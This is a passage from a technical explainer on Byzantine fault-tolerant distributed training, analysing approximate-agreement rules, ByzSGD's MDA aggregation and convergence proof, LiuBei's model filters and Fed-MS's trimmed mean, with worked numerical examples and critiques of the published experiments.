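In the six-server example, f = 1 and each server waits for five values. In the unfavourable delivery where the median made no progress, A receives −9, 0, 0, 0.5 and 1. Under Dolev and colleagues' rule, it discards −9 and 1, averages the first and third of the remaining values, 0 and 0.5, and moves to 0.25. D receives 0, 0.5, 1, 1 and 9, keeps 0.5, 1 and 1, and moves to 0.75. The spread between A and D falls from 1 to 0.5 with the same messages because the rule uses values on either side of the middle one, which the median ignores.

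The rule works because any two correct machines receive mostly the same values. Each machine's list of n − f values can contain up to f false ones and up to f correct ones that the other machine did not receive, so the lists differ in at most 2f places. After trimming, a machine picks values 2f places apart. Dolev and colleagues prove that the first value either machine picks is then no larger than the second value the other picks, and so on up the list. The intervals between the two machines' first picks, second picks and so on therefore never overlap, and their lengths add up to at most the original spread. In the example, A picks 0 and 0.5 while D picks 0.5 and 1, so the intervals run from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1. When each machine averages its picks, the two averages differ by at most the original spread divided by the number of picks. There are at least two picks when n ≥ 5f + 1,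 three when n ≥ 7f + 1, and so on.

Dolev and colleagues also show that no rule of this kind can guarantee faster progress in a single round if its result must always lie within the range of the correct values. A variation on their argument shows why such rules need more than 5f machines. Suppose there are five machines with f = 1, and the correct values are 0, 0, 1 and 1. One machine with the value 0 receives 0, 0, 1 and a false 0. It can't rule out that the single 1 is false and every correct machine holds 0, so it must stay at 0. By the same reasoning, a machine that receives 1, 1, 0 and a false 1 must stay at 1. These deliveries can repeat forever, so the values may never get closer. Five servers are ByzSGD's minimum for f = 1, so at that size no other safe way of combining the values from one exchange could replace the random-delivery assumption. With six servers, however, trimming works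 in cases where the median can fail.

*Asynchronous Approximate Agreement with Quadratic Communication* (2024) explains that resilience is lower on an asynchronous network because a machine may not receive every honest value in a round. On a synchronous network, where each machine receives them all, Dolev and colleagues need only 3f + 1 machines.

Reducing the requirement to 3f + 1 machines on an asynchronous network takes extra communication. *Optimal resilience asynchronous approximate agreement* (Abraham, Amit and Dolev, 2005) combines reliable broadcast, which rules out equivocation, with a witness technique that makes the lists overlap more. Each machine reports the n − f values it has accepted, then waits for n − f witnesses, which are machines whose reported values it has also accepted. Any two correct machines share at least one correct witness, so they have at least n − f values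 in common. In the example with five machines, the two correct machines would share at least four values and could no longer reach opposite conclusions.

Attiya, Flam and Welch reach a related conclusion in *Brief Announcement* (2025), which finds that algorithms with the standard, "canonical" round structure may need an unbounded number of rounds at optimal resilience. The extra messages increase communication, though. *SoK*, a 2026 survey of approximate agreement, lists an optimally resilient protocol whose communication grows with n³ per round, and a newer one that reduces this to n². The difference is modest for four or seven servers, but each value here would be a whole model unless the servers broadcast hashes and fetch the models separately.

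| Method | Servers needed | f = 1 | f = 2 | f = 5 | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, main text of ByzSGD | 3f + 2 | 5 | 8 | 17 | Random |
| Median, condition in ByzSGD's appendix | 5f + 4 | 9 | 14 | 29 | Random |
| Trimming (Dolev and colleagues) | 5f + 1 | 6 | 11 | 26 | Any |
| Broadcast and witnesses (Abraham and colleagues) | 3f + 1 | 4 | 7 | 16 | Any |

These algorithms work on single numbers, but servers can apply them to each coordinate of a model separately, as they do with the median. If trimming halves the gap in every coordinate, it also halves Δ, so a factor of ½ could replace 1 − ρ/4 in this part of ByzSGD's proof. The results again stay within the box of correct values. Classical approximate agreement for vectors is stricter and requires the result to be a weighted average of the correct vectors. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note in *Collaborative Learning in the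 Jungle* that this takes more than f(d + 2) machines, which for ResNet-50 would mean over 23 million machines to tolerate a single Byzantine one.

For the seven hospitals, trimming looks like the better choice. With seven servers, both trimming and ByzSGD's median tolerate one Byzantine server, but trimming guarantees that each exchange halves the drift, even if an attacker controls the delays. The median becomes attractive when servers are scarce, since tolerating two Byzantine servers takes eight servers with the median and 11 with trimming. With broadcast and witnesses, the hospitals could tolerate two Byzantine servers using the seven they already have, but each exchange would require more messages.

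## ByzSGD and its convergence guarantee

The median exchange keeps the models on ByzSGD's servers close together. ByzSGD combines gradients with MDA, where GuanYu uses Multi-Krum, and its servers exchange models only once every T steps instead of at every step. El-Mhamdi and colleagues presented this protocol in a paper that merges GuanYu with *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*. For the 2022 journal version, they added a PyTorch implementation to the original one in TensorFlow.

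### The algorithm

The correct servers start from the same random seed, so their first models are identical. Each training step then runs as follows:

1. Each server sends its model to every worker.
2. Each worker takes the coordinate-wise median of the first models to arrive, up to its quorum. It estimates the gradient at that median and sends the estimate to every server.
3. Each server waits for a quorum of gradients, combines them with MDA and updates its own model.
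4. At every T-th step, each server also sends its updated model to the other servers and replaces it with the median of a quorum of models.

During the scatter phase, servers carry out only the first three actions and send nothing to each other. The fourth action is the gather phase. An ordinary step therefore takes two communication rounds, the same as with a single server, whereas GuanYu takes three.

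MDA needs a quorum of only 2f + 1 gradients, so ByzSGD needs 3f + 1 workers instead of GuanYu's 3f + 3. The seven hospitals could tolerate two Byzantine workers instead of one, though still only one Byzantine server.

MDA also tolerates much more noise than Krum. With 18 workers, five of them Byzantine, and a quorum of 13, MDA averages eight of the 13 gradients. The factor in its noise condition is therefore 2 · 5/8 = 1.25, and the noise may reach 0.8 times the length of the true gradient. Krum's limit in the same setting was 0.05, and meeting it would require batches more than 250 times as large. (The condition in the ByzSGD paper divides by the number of correct workers, 13, instead of 8, which is too lenient for a server that has received only 13 gradients.) The search for the closest subset is manageable at this size because a server computes the distances between 78 pairs of gradients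 once, then uses them to compare 1,287 subsets.

### Why the servers drift apart

The servers' updates differ even though all servers receive gradients from the same workers. Suppose there are four workers, one of them Byzantine, and each server waits for three gradients. The correct workers send 0, 0.5 and 1, but the 0.5 reaches both servers too late to be used. The Byzantine worker sends −0.9 to server A and 1.9 to server B. Server A has −0.9, 0 and 1, so MDA averages the closest pair, −0.9 and 0, and returns −0.45. Server B has 0, 1 and 1.9, so MDA returns 1.45. With a learning rate of 0.1, the two servers' models, which were identical before the update, are now 0.19 apart.

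Different quorums can cause drift even if every worker is correct. If four correct workers send gradients of 0, 0.4, 1 and 1.2, a server that receives the first three gets 0.2 from MDA, and a server that receives the last three gets 1.1. El-Mhamdi and colleagues write that the difference would be zero without Byzantine workers, but that holds only if every server receives every gradient.

The scatter phase does not close these gaps. In ordinary training, the gradient at a stray model would tend to push it back. In ByzSGD, the workers compute their gradients at the medians of several models, so a stray server receives much the same gradients as the others and stays about as far away. The workers' medians also differ slightly, which spreads the correct gradients further apart and gives the Byzantine workers more room to distort the aggregated gradient.

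### The factor of three

MDA limits how far apart a single step can push two servers. Let D be the largest distance between any two correct gradients at that step. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the MDA results on two correct servers are at most 3D apart.

As shown earlier, the subset that MDA averages contains at least one correct gradient and is no wider than the correct gradients, so its diameter is at most D. This still holds when a server has only a quorum of q ≥ 2f + 1 gradients. Let a be a correct gradient in server A's subset. Every member of the subset lies within D of a, so their average also lies within D of a. By the same argument, server B's result lies within D of some correct gradient b. Since a and b are at most D apart, the two results are at most 3D apart.

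The true limit is somewhat lower, because only the Byzantine members can pull the average away from the correct ones, and they make up at most f of the q − f members. Each result therefore lies within D · f/(q − f) of an average of correct gradients, and two such averages are at most D apart. This gives

(1 + 2f/(q − f)) · D

The limit is 2.25D for five Byzantine workers and a quorum of 13. For one Byzantine worker and a quorum of three, it is 2D, so the attack above, which produced a gap of 1.9 when D was 1, was close to the worst possible. The factor multiplying D approaches three only when f is large and the quorum is as small as the protocol allows.

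### How long a scatter phase may last

The limit on T follows from this bound and the smoothness of the loss. Let l be the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, meaning that the gradients at two models never differ by more than l times the distance between the models. Let η₁ be the learning rate at the first step, which is the largest rate because the rate falls during training.

Suppose that the correct machines' models are never more than K apart. Their gradients then differ by at most l · K, and the MDA results on two servers by at most 3 · l · K. Each step moves the servers apart by at most η₁ times that, so after T steps the gap is at most 3 · l · η₁ · K · T. For this to be no more than K, the scatter phase must satisfy

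T ≤ 1/(3 · l · η₁)

For example, the loss θ² has the gradient 2θ, so l = 2. With η₁ = 0.01, the limit is 16.7, so the servers must exchange models at least once every 16 steps. With η₁ = 0.001, they can wait up to 166 steps. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give 333 as the largest safe value in their experiments, which implies that l · η₁ was about 0.001. Computing l exactly for a large neural network is impractical, so an operator has to estimate it. If the true value is ten times the estimate, a T set at the estimated limit is ten times too long.

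This derivation ignores gradient noise. All correct models are identical at the start of training, so K is zero and the derivation implies that they never separate. But workers draw different training examples, so they send different gradients even for the same model, as with servers A and B.

With noise included, the limit on T still allows drift, but it keeps the extra disagreement this causes between correct gradients comparable to the disagreement from noise alone. For example, a model might have one parameter, with noise alone spreading the correct gradients over a range s and the servers beginning a scatter phase with identical models. If the drift so far is Δ, the correct gradients span at most s + l · Δ, and the next step adds at most 3η₁ times that range to the drift. After 1/(3 · l · η₁) steps, the drift is at most 1.7 · s/l and the correct gradients span at most 2.7 · s. A scatter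 phase twice as long would allow 7.4 · s.

### The two parts of the convergence proof

El-Mhamdi and colleagues first prove that the drift between correct servers shrinks to zero, and then that each server's updates point downhill on average.

The first part combines the drift that a training step adds with the contraction that a median exchange brings about. If Δₜ is the sum of the coordinate-wise gaps at step t, its expected value after one step and one exchange is at most

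(1 + 3dlηₜ − ρ/4) · Δₜ + 6dηₜhσ′

Here d is the number of parameters, ρ is the probability of the least likely delivery pattern, h is the number of correct workers, and σ′ is an upper bound on the average error of a worker's gradient. Once the learning rate is small enough, the factor in front of Δₜ falls below 1, and the noise term is proportional to the learning rate, so the drift tends to zero as the learning rate does. For example, if each step multiplied the drift by 0.9 and added 2η, the drift would settle near 20η, which is 2 when η = 0.1 and 0.02 when η = 0.001.

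The formula assumes an exchange at every step, but the algorithm has one only every T steps. This gap in the argument is easy to close, because the drift's growth over T steps also becomes negligible as the learning rate falls, and the next exchange outweighs it. This works for any fixed T, so the drift would tend to zero even if T exceeded the limit above. The limit matters early in training, when the learning rate is high.

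The learning rate can take a very long time to become "small enough", though. CifarNet, the network in the paper's accuracy tests, has about 1.76 million parameters. With five servers, one of them Byzantine, and a quorum of four models, ρ is at most 1/256. If l · η₁ is 0.001 and the learning rate falls in proportion to 1/t, the factor stays above 1 for the first 5.4 million steps, whereas the accuracy runs lasted about 1,400. Most of this delay comes from d, because the proof allows for every coordinate drifting as much as the whole vector can. The proof thus establishes the drift's eventual behavior but doesn't cover the experiments.

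For the second part, let u be a server's complete update, including the effect of any exchange, divided by the learning rate and with its sign reversed so that it plays the role of a gradient. The expected inner product of u with the true gradient is at least

‖∇L‖² − (9hσ′ + Cdl²/ρ) · ‖∇L‖

for some constant C. If this is positive, the average update lowers the loss, at least for small steps. One would expect the second term to disappear as the servers' models converge, but it doesn't. An exchange moves a server by an amount proportional to the drift, the drift is proportional to the learning rate, and so is an ordinary gradient step. Both shrink together, so the exchanges keep disturbing the direction of the updates by the same relative amount.

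### A theorem at odds with its own assumption

According to the theorem, the true gradient tends to zero at every correct server's model. But the inner product is guaranteed to be positive only if ‖∇L‖ is larger than 9hσ′ + Cdl²/ρ. El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore assume that the gradient's norm is always at least this large at every correct server. They state this assumption in the main text but omit it from the appendix's list of assumptions. A norm that stays above a positive number cannot tend to zero, so the assumption contradicts the theorem's conclusion. MDA's noise condition also fails where the gradient is zero, which causes a similar conflict, as it did for earlier robust rules.

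The argument does support a weaker conclusion. While the gradient is longer than the threshold, updates point downhill on average, so training should keep making progress until the model reaches a region where the gradient is shorter. Inside that region the proof no longer guarantees that updates point downhill on average, and the model may move around or leave. El-Mhamdi and colleagues similarly write, in explaining their experiments, that MDA ensures convergence "only to a ball around the optimal solution", meaning a local minimum. Even that is slightly too strong, because the gradient can also be small near a saddle point or a maximum.

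The region that the proof guarantees is large. With 13 correct workers, the noise term alone requires a gradient longer than 117σ′, while MDA's condition in the earlier example required a gradient only about 1.25 times the noise. Closing that gap with larger batches would take nearly 9,000 times as many examples per step. Much of the threshold probably comes from loose bounds. For example, the proof replaces the largest error among the correct workers with the sum of all their errors.

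Reaching a zero gradient would require the noise to vanish. The drift would then shrink faster than the learning rate, and the disturbance from the exchanges would vanish too. In principle, an operator could bring the noise toward zero by steadily increasing the batch size during training. Lowering the learning rate alone is not enough, because it shrinks the steps without making their direction more reliable.

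The claim that the servers' models converge to one another is better supported. It assumes random message delivery, bounded noise, a smooth loss and a decreasing learning rate, but no lower bound on the gradient.

### Data that differ between workers

The proof also assumes that all workers draw their examples from the same distribution, so that each correct gradient equals the true gradient plus noise. The hospital consortium doesn't meet this condition. Suppose six hospitals send gradients near 1, while hospital C, with its unusual patients, sends −2. The average is about 0.57. With f = 2 and a quorum of five, MDA averages the three closest gradients, which never include hospital C's, and returns about 1. Hospital C's patients would not influence the model at any step, even if no machine were Byzantine. Larger batches wouldn't help, because the difference comes from the patients, not from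 sampling.

If the differences between hospitals were bounded, the servers' models would still converge to each other, because those differences affect the drift in the same way as noise does. But the model they agreed on would serve some hospitals badly. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) established tight lower bounds for this setting, which limit how much a better proof or rule can help. Training on differing data can still work, however. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (2025) divides such data among ten clients, one of them Byzantine, and compares several rules, including MDA. Its own rule, which approximates the geometric median, can reach over 78% accuracy in every setting tested, including crashes and reversed gradients.

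The remaining assumptions are mostly standard. The learning rates must add up to infinity, so that the parameters can move as far as they need to. The squares of the rates must have a finite sum, so that the accumulated noise stays bounded. A rate proportional to 1/t at step t meets both conditions. Very far from the origin, the gradient must have some minimum length and point roughly outwards, which prevents the parameters from growing without limit. Adding a small penalty on large weights ensures this. The loss must also be three times differentiable. This isn't strictly true for networks such as ResNet-50, because the slope of their activation function jumps at zero.

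### Accuracy with a Byzantine server

El-Mhamdi and colleagues trained CifarNet on CIFAR-10 to test whether training succeeds outside the conditions of the proof. Without an attack, ByzSGD's final accuracy was about 5% below ordinary TensorFlow's, and the gap widened with smaller batches. They attribute the lower accuracy to MDA, which guarantees convergence only to a ball around the minimum.

Training also reached high accuracy when one Byzantine server used any of the four attacks described earlier (reversed, random, partly zeroed and slightly enlarged weights). However, *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* reports the same four attacks, including the multiplier of 1.035, for its synchronous protocol with four servers. The merged paper probably reuses those runs, which had too few servers for asynchronous ByzSGD, since it needs at least five to tolerate one Byzantine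 server.

The difference matters because workers in the synchronous protocol download one model at a time and test it before using it. Those tests rejected every model that the Byzantine server sent. If the runs are the same, they are good evidence that the tests work, but they show little about how well the median in asynchronous ByzSGD withstands a Byzantine server.

The 2020 paper adds a comparison of different values of T under the reversed-model attack. With T = 1, where the servers exchange models at every step, accuracy rose more slowly but most steadily. With longer scatter phases, up to 333 steps, accuracy fluctuated more towards the end of training, although every run converged. Without an attack, T made almost no difference to accuracy after a given number of updates, since the correct servers' models hardly drifted apart. Frequent exchanges therefore seem useful mainly as protection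 against attacks. El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave the best value of T as an open question that depends on the model and the data.

A run of 1,000 steps with T = 333 contains only four exchanges, one of them at the first step. It can show that training survives long scatter phases, but it gives little evidence on whether repeated exchanges bring the servers' parameters closer together.

### Accuracy with Byzantine workers

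In separate runs, Byzantine workers carried out the "a little is enough" attack. El-Mhamdi and colleagues chose the strongest shift they could for each setting. The attack had little effect with 2 of 18, 3 of 21 or 4 of 20 workers Byzantine, and became clearly visible only when more than a fifth were. The drop in accuracy from 67% to about 40% mentioned earlier occurred with 8 of 20 workers Byzantine.

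That last run is outside the asynchronous guarantee, which requires 25 workers to tolerate eight Byzantine ones and allows at most six among 20, so it doesn't refute the theorem. The result was the same for the earlier synchronous protocol, where 17 workers would have been enough. The paper reports no run with five or six Byzantine workers out of 20. Those cases would be the most informative, because the attack may already do serious damage while the number of Byzantine workers is still within the limit. The noise measurements give reason for concern, since even batches of 256 were too small to meet MDA's condition with five Byzantine workers.

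Larger batches improved both accuracy and robustness when El-Mhamdi and colleagues compared batches of 100, 250, 500 and 2,000 examples with eight of 20 workers Byzantine. Going from 100 to 2,000 cuts the noise by a factor of about 4.5 but takes 20 times as much computation per step. With 2,000 examples each, the 20 workers would together process 40,000 per step, most of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. At that size, the method is closer to computing the exact gradient than to ordinary SGD, and it loses much of the benefit of small random batches.

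El-Mhamdi and colleagues never tested more than one Byzantine server at a time, and they tested attacks by workers separately. The proof also covers several Byzantine servers that coordinate with Byzantine workers, for example by using false gradients to push the servers' models apart and then false models to keep them apart, but no experiment included such an attack. The accuracy tests used only one network, the fairly small CifarNet. ResNet-50 has 13 times as many parameters, but it was used only to measure speed. Since the proof's bound on drift grows with the number of parameters, good accuracy on CifarNet is weak evidence that a larger model would withstand the same attacks.

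## Workers that check the models they receive

Workers in ByzSGD can protect themselves from false models with two kinds of model filter. In the asynchronous version, a worker downloads a quorum of models and takes their median, without deciding which of them are false. If message delays have a known bound, a worker can download just one model, as long as it can judge whether that model is plausible and reject it if not.

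### Predicting the next model

The test for single models comes from LiuBei, the protocol that *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* introduced in November 2019. (Liu Bei was the warlord whom the general Guan Yu served.) El-Mhamdi and colleagues later merged it into ByzSGD as the synchronous version. The servers behave as before, but the worker's part of an ordinary step is new:

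1. The worker sends its gradient gₜ to all servers. While they aggregate, it applies the same gradient to its own copy of the model, which gives the prediction θ̂ₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηgₜ.
2. It downloads the updated model from one server and estimates the gradient gₜ₊₁ at that model.
3. It applies two tests, the Lipschitz filter and the outliers filter. If the model passes both, the worker keeps it and uses gₜ₊₁ in the next step. Otherwise it discards both the model and the gradient and asks the next server.

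Each worker goes through the servers in rotation from a random starting point, so with four servers, about a quarter of the workers start with any given server. If correct models always pass the test, a worker needs at most f + 1 downloads per step. Each rejection also wastes a gradient computation, because the worker has to compute a gradient to test the model.

Every T steps, the workers skip the tests. They download the models of all servers after the exchange and combine them. LiuBei uses the "mean around median", which averages the n − f values closest to the median in each coordinate. The text of the ByzSGD paper uses the median instead, but its worker pseudocode still has the older rule.

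### The Lipschitz filter

The first test asks whether the gradient has changed more than usual. The worker computes

k = ‖gₜ₊₁ − gₜ‖ / ‖θ̂ₜ₊₁ − θₜ‖

which is a rough estimate of the Lipschitz constant l, the limit on how fast the gradient changes as the model moves. It accepts the model if k is no higher than the (n − f)/n quantile of all the values it has computed so far. With four servers and f = 1, this is the level that three quarters of the earlier values do not exceed. Kardam had already used a similar test against Byzantine workers.

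The denominator is the length of the worker's own predicted step, η‖gₜ‖, and does not depend on the downloaded model. A false model can therefore lower k only by having a gradient close to gₜ, not by being far away.

For example, a worker might be at θ = 1 with a learning rate of 0.001 and a loss of ½θ², whose gradient is θ. A correct server sends a model near 0.999, so k is about 1. If a Byzantine server sends 1.37, which is uphill, the gradient changes by 0.37 and k is 370, so the filter rejects the model.

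Gradient noise makes the test much worse at telling false models from correct ones. Suppose each gradient estimate has a standard deviation of 0.3, well within what MDA tolerates with 8 of 20 workers Byzantine. Two estimates at the same model typically differ by 0.42, so k is around 420 even for a correct model. If one ignores the noise in the denominator, a filter that accepts 75% of correct models also accepts about 59% of the false ones at 1.37. The filter may do better with millions of parameters, because the length of the noise vector then varies less from batch to batch. The false model's gradient difference would be about a third longer than a correct one's.

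The learning rate causes a second problem. When noise dominates, k is proportional to 1/η. ByzSGD's convergence theorem requires η to fall towards zero, so k should keep rising. Correct models would then produce increasingly high values of k compared with the worker's past values, and the filter could reject most of them. Comparing k with recent values only, or multiplying it by η, would probably help.

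### The outliers filter

The second test, which the LiuBei paper calls the "models filter", limits the distance between the downloaded model and the worker's prediction. The worker accepts the model θ′ only if

‖θ̂ₜ₊₁ − θ′‖ < η‖g‖ · ((3T + 2)(n − f)/(4f) + 2((t − 1) mod T))

Here n and f refer to workers, and η and g are the learning rate and the worker's gradient at the latest exchange. (The published formula takes them from step T · (t mod T), which is presumably a mistake, since t = 340 and T = 333 would give step 2,331.) A convenient unit for the margin is η‖g‖, the length of one ordinary training step.

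The bound adds up three reasons why a correct server's model may differ from the prediction:

- The server aggregates all gradients with MDA, whereas the worker uses only its own. Under MDA's noise condition, the paper limits this difference to (n − f)/(2f) units.
- The server and the worker may have started from different models. The paper allows ¾ · T(n − f)/f units for this.
- The gap can widen after the exchange, for which the bound adds two units per step.

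With 20 workers, eight of them Byzantine, and T = 333, the first term is 0.75 units and the second is about 374.6. The margin just after an exchange is therefore about 375 units, nearly all of it to allow for drift from the previous scatter phase. The exchange is supposed to remove that drift, but the bound still includes it.

The earlier noise measurements showed that the batches in these experiments were too small to meet MDA's condition, so the first term is not reliable. This hardly matters, because the margin is so wide that the first term makes up only 0.2% of it.

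El-Mhamdi and colleagues also use the bound in their convergence proof for the synchronous version. They argue that the drift between correct servers is limited by the length of the gradient at the latest exchange, and that this length tends to zero because SGD converges, so the drift vanishes. This argument is circular, because the proof has to establish convergence. But it is easy to fix, because the bound also contains the learning rate, which tends to zero by assumption. The drift therefore vanishes as long as the gradients stay bounded.

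### Why the worker needs both tests

The Lipschitz filter alone would accept a model that is arbitrarily far away, as long as its gradient is similar to the one at the worker's current model. Suppose the loss equals θ whenever θ is above 1, so its gradient there is 1. A worker at θ = 5 receives the model 500 from a Byzantine server. Without noise, the gradient is the same at both models, so k is zero, its best possible value, and the filter accepts the new model even though its loss is 100 times as high. With η = 0.001, the outliers filter allows a distance of only 0.375 and rejects the model.

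The outliers filter alone would accept any nearby model, including one that lies uphill. The model 1.37 in the earlier example is 0.371 from the prediction of 0.999, just inside the margin of 0.375, so only the Lipschitz filter can stop it.

A bad model can still pass both tests. With the loss that equals θ, a server could send 5.3 instead of 500. This raises the loss, but it is within the margin and leaves the gradient unchanged. Neither test checks the loss itself, even though the worker has usually computed it on the way to the gradient. A check on the loss would catch 500 but would be unlikely to catch 5.3, because ordinary variation between batches can easily hide so small an increase.

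### More than 3f servers and bounded delays

The Lipschitz filter has only an upper limit, so a Byzantine server can pass it by sending a model that barely changes the gradient. The LiuBei paper describes this as the worst attack on the filter, because such a model looks legitimate but contributes almost nothing to training.

The filter can accept Byzantine models, so there must be enough servers for the correct models to outnumber them. Out of every n models a worker downloads, the filter accepts about n − f. In the worst case, these include all f Byzantine models, which leaves n − 2f correct ones. So n − 2f must exceed f, which means n must be greater than 3f. When f = 1, a worker in this worst case accepts two correct models for each Byzantine one if there are four servers, but only one if there are three.

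LiuBei therefore requires 3f + 1 servers, and the synchronous version of ByzSGD requires 3f + 2. In a synchronous network, workers could robustly combine the models of all servers with only 2f + 1 servers, but they would have to download every model at each step. The filters reduce this communication but require more servers.

Both tests also depend on bounded delays. The prediction is useful only if the server's update used the worker's gradient, and on an asynchronous network a correct server may have updated without it. The worker also needs a deadline for giving up on an unresponsive server and asking the next one.

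### What an attacker can do inside the margin

The outliers filter allows a margin of 375 training steps, which is longer than the whole scatter phase of 333 steps. A Byzantine server can therefore keep sending the model from the latest exchange. After s steps of at most one unit each, that model is at most s units out of date, while the margin has grown to about 375 + 2s units. The outdated model always passes the outliers filter, and gradient noise may hide it from the Lipschitz filter.

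The damage from a false model is indirect. The worker does not pass the model on, but it computes its gradient there and sends that to the servers. By the definition of l, moving a model by some distance changes its gradient by at most l times that distance. If T is at the limit of 1/(3lη), one can convert the margin into the largest possible error in the gradient, as a percentage of ‖g‖. For 20 workers and T = 333, this gives:

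| Byzantine workers allowed | Margin after an exchange (units) | Largest gradient error | Margin before the next exchange (units) | Largest gradient error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 375 | 38% | 1,037 | 104% |
| 4 | 1,001 | 100% | 1,663 | 166% |
| 1 | 4,755 | 476% | 5,417 | 542% |

An error of 38% can turn the gradient by at most 22 degrees, so it still points the right way. Above 100%, the gradient can vanish or reverse. These worst cases assume that the loss curves as sharply as l permits in the direction the attacker chooses.

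The filter becomes looser as the number of Byzantine workers, f, falls. MDA tolerates more noise when f is small, and the bound counts all of that noise as legitimate difference between models. When f = 0, the formula divides by zero and sets no limit.

Accepting false models can also push the number of gradients an attacker influences above the limit on Byzantine workers. With 20 workers, eight of them Byzantine, and four servers, one of them Byzantine, about three of the 12 correct workers ask the Byzantine server first at each step. If they accept its models, the attacker influences 11 of the 20 gradients, although MDA is meant to tolerate only eight. The attacker only partly controls the three additional gradients, because they are genuine gradients at a badly chosen point. But the proof for MDA assumes that all 12 correct workers estimate nearly the same gradient.

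Two Byzantine servers could use the margin twice if they are next to each other in the rotation. The first moves a worker's model by almost 375 units, and the second moves it by almost 375 more, because the worker makes its next prediction from the model it has just accepted. A correct model is now nearly 750 units away, so the worker rejects the models of correct servers until the rotation returns to a Byzantine one. This could continue until the next exchange, when the worker again combines the models of all servers. Both false models would also have to pass the Lipschitz filter, so the attack may be difficult in practice, but it shows that the limit of f + 1 downloads is not guaranteed. El-Mhamdi and colleagues tested only one Byzantine server, which cannot do this because the worker asks a correct server at the next step.

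A worker that accepts a single model also loses the median's protection against weights crafted to extract training data, because it uses the accepted model unchanged.

### Error rates, accuracy and speed

El-Mhamdi and colleagues counted the correct models that workers rejected over 500 steps, with one server in four declared Byzantine. They give these shares of all the models that servers sent:

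| Attack by the server | Correct models rejected |
|---|---|
| None | Under 1% |
| Reversed model | Up to 25% |
| Random, partly zeroed or slightly enlarged weights | At most 3.5% |

In the first result, the Lipschitz filter rejected fewer than 1% of correct models, which is surprisingly few. With four servers, its threshold is the 75th percentile of earlier values of k, so it would reject a quarter of correct models if k simply fluctuated around a constant level. Therefore k probably fell during those 500 steps, and high values from early training kept the threshold loose. A loose threshold seldom rejects correct models, but it also makes an attacker's models more likely to pass.

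The reversed model was most effective with T at 50 or more. El-Mhamdi and colleagues say that wasted bandwidth can never exceed 25%, because one server in four is Byzantine. This would make sense for rejections of the Byzantine server's own models, but neither test ties the number of correct models rejected to the number of Byzantine servers. The figure may therefore mix the two kinds of rejection. In any case, the attack only slows training, since the worker requests a model from another server after each rejection.

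Workers accepted none of the Byzantine server's models in LiuBei's tests, although some of the models passed one of the two filters. But none of the four attacks took the filters' thresholds into account. The all-seeing adversary in the proof could estimate both thresholds and send a model just inside them.

Without an attack, LiuBei's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 5% below TensorFlow's. GuanYu, which has none of LiuBei's filters, lost about as much accuracy, so the filters probably didn't cause the loss.

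The filters mainly improve speed. LiuBei took about 24% longer than TensorFlow to converge. It completed about 70% more updates per second than GuanYu, with a larger advantage for larger models, and it needs fewer messages and communication rounds. Its speed didn't depend on how many Byzantine machines the operator allowed for, because machines wait for all replies regardless. All these runs used CPUs. The LiuBei paper predicts a greater advantage with GPUs, which would finish the computation sooner and leave communication as a larger share of each step.

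### Fed-MS and the trimmed mean

Fed-MS, the design by Qi and colleagues for outdoor edge servers, belongs to the second kind of filter. Its clients combine the models of all servers and reject none of them outright. Each round has four steps:

1. Each client trains its model for a few steps on its own data.
2. It uploads the result to one server, which it picks at random.
3. Each server takes the plain average of the models it has received and sends that to all clients.
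4. Each client combines the servers' models with a trimmed mean, discarding B values from each end if B servers may be Byzantine.

Fewer than half of the servers may be Byzantine, so a system with ten servers can tolerate up to four Byzantine ones. Qi and colleagues write the limit as B ≤ P/2, where B is the number of Byzantine servers and P is the total, but if exactly half were Byzantine, the trimmed mean would have no values left to average.

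Each server in Fed-MS computes a new average of the clients' models in every round instead of maintaining a model of its own, so the servers don't need an exchange among themselves to avoid drifting apart. Equivocation can leave clients with different models, but each server then averages several clients' models, which brings the models closer together again.

Each client uploads its model to one server chosen at random, which keeps uploads as low as in ordinary federated learning, although with ten servers each client downloads ten models instead of one. The random choice also weakens selective omission. If two of the ten servers are Byzantine, hospital C's model reaches a correct server in 80% of rounds, whatever the attacker does.

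The averages on different servers vary because each covers only some of the clients. With 50 clients and ten servers, a server receives five models on average. In about 5% of rounds, at least one server receives none, and the algorithm does not specify what that server should send.

Qi and colleagues prove that the gap between the expected loss and its minimum shrinks in proportion to 1/R after R rounds, the same rate as without Byzantine servers. The constant multiplying 1/R depends strongly on B, through the factor 4P/(P − 2B)². With ten servers, this factor is 1.1 if two are Byzantine and 10 if four are. The corresponding factor for the clients' local training is 8, so two Byzantine servers add little to the bound, while having four more than doubles it.

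The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount and so has a single minimum. Neural networks don't have such a loss. The rate therefore can't be compared with ByzSGD's theorem, which gives a weaker guarantee but allows non-convex losses.

### CIFAR-10 with two Byzantine servers

The experiments used 50 clients, ten servers and MobileNet V2, a small image classifier for mobile devices. Two Byzantine servers carried out one of four attacks:

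- Noise: the server adds random noise to its average.
- Random: it replaces the average with numbers between −10 and 10.
- Safeguard: it subtracts 60% of the latest round's change from the average.
- Backward: it sends its average from two rounds earlier.

After 60 epochs, Fed-MS reached between 73% and 76% accuracy under all four attacks, so the abstract's "at least 76%" is slightly too high. Without any attack, both Fed-MS and ordinary federated learning reached about 75%, so the trimmed mean seems to reduce accuracy very little. As the number of servers sending noise rose from one to three, Fed-MS stayed at about the same level, while ordinary federated learning fell from 48% to 25%.

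When two servers were Byzantine but clients discarded only one value from each end, accuracy stayed below 20% under the random and safeguard attacks. In the random attack, this is because one Byzantine value can survive the trimming. If the two servers send 8 and 5 for some weight, the client discards the 8 but averages the 5 with seven other values, which shifts the weight by about 0.6, a large change for a neural network weight. An operator should therefore err toward a larger B.

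The result for the safeguard attack is harder to explain. As described, the attack undoes 60% of one round's progress on two of ten servers, so a plain average would still keep 88% of that progress. This should slow training only a little, but accuracy fell to near 10%, the level expected from guessing. The attack in the experiment was probably stronger than its formula suggests.

Qi and colleagues also varied how much the clients' data differed. With the most uneven split, accuracy after 60 epochs was about 70%, roughly eight percentage points lower than with nearly identical data. Fed-MS thus coped with moderately different data, at least under the noise attack with honest clients.

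### One corrupt client

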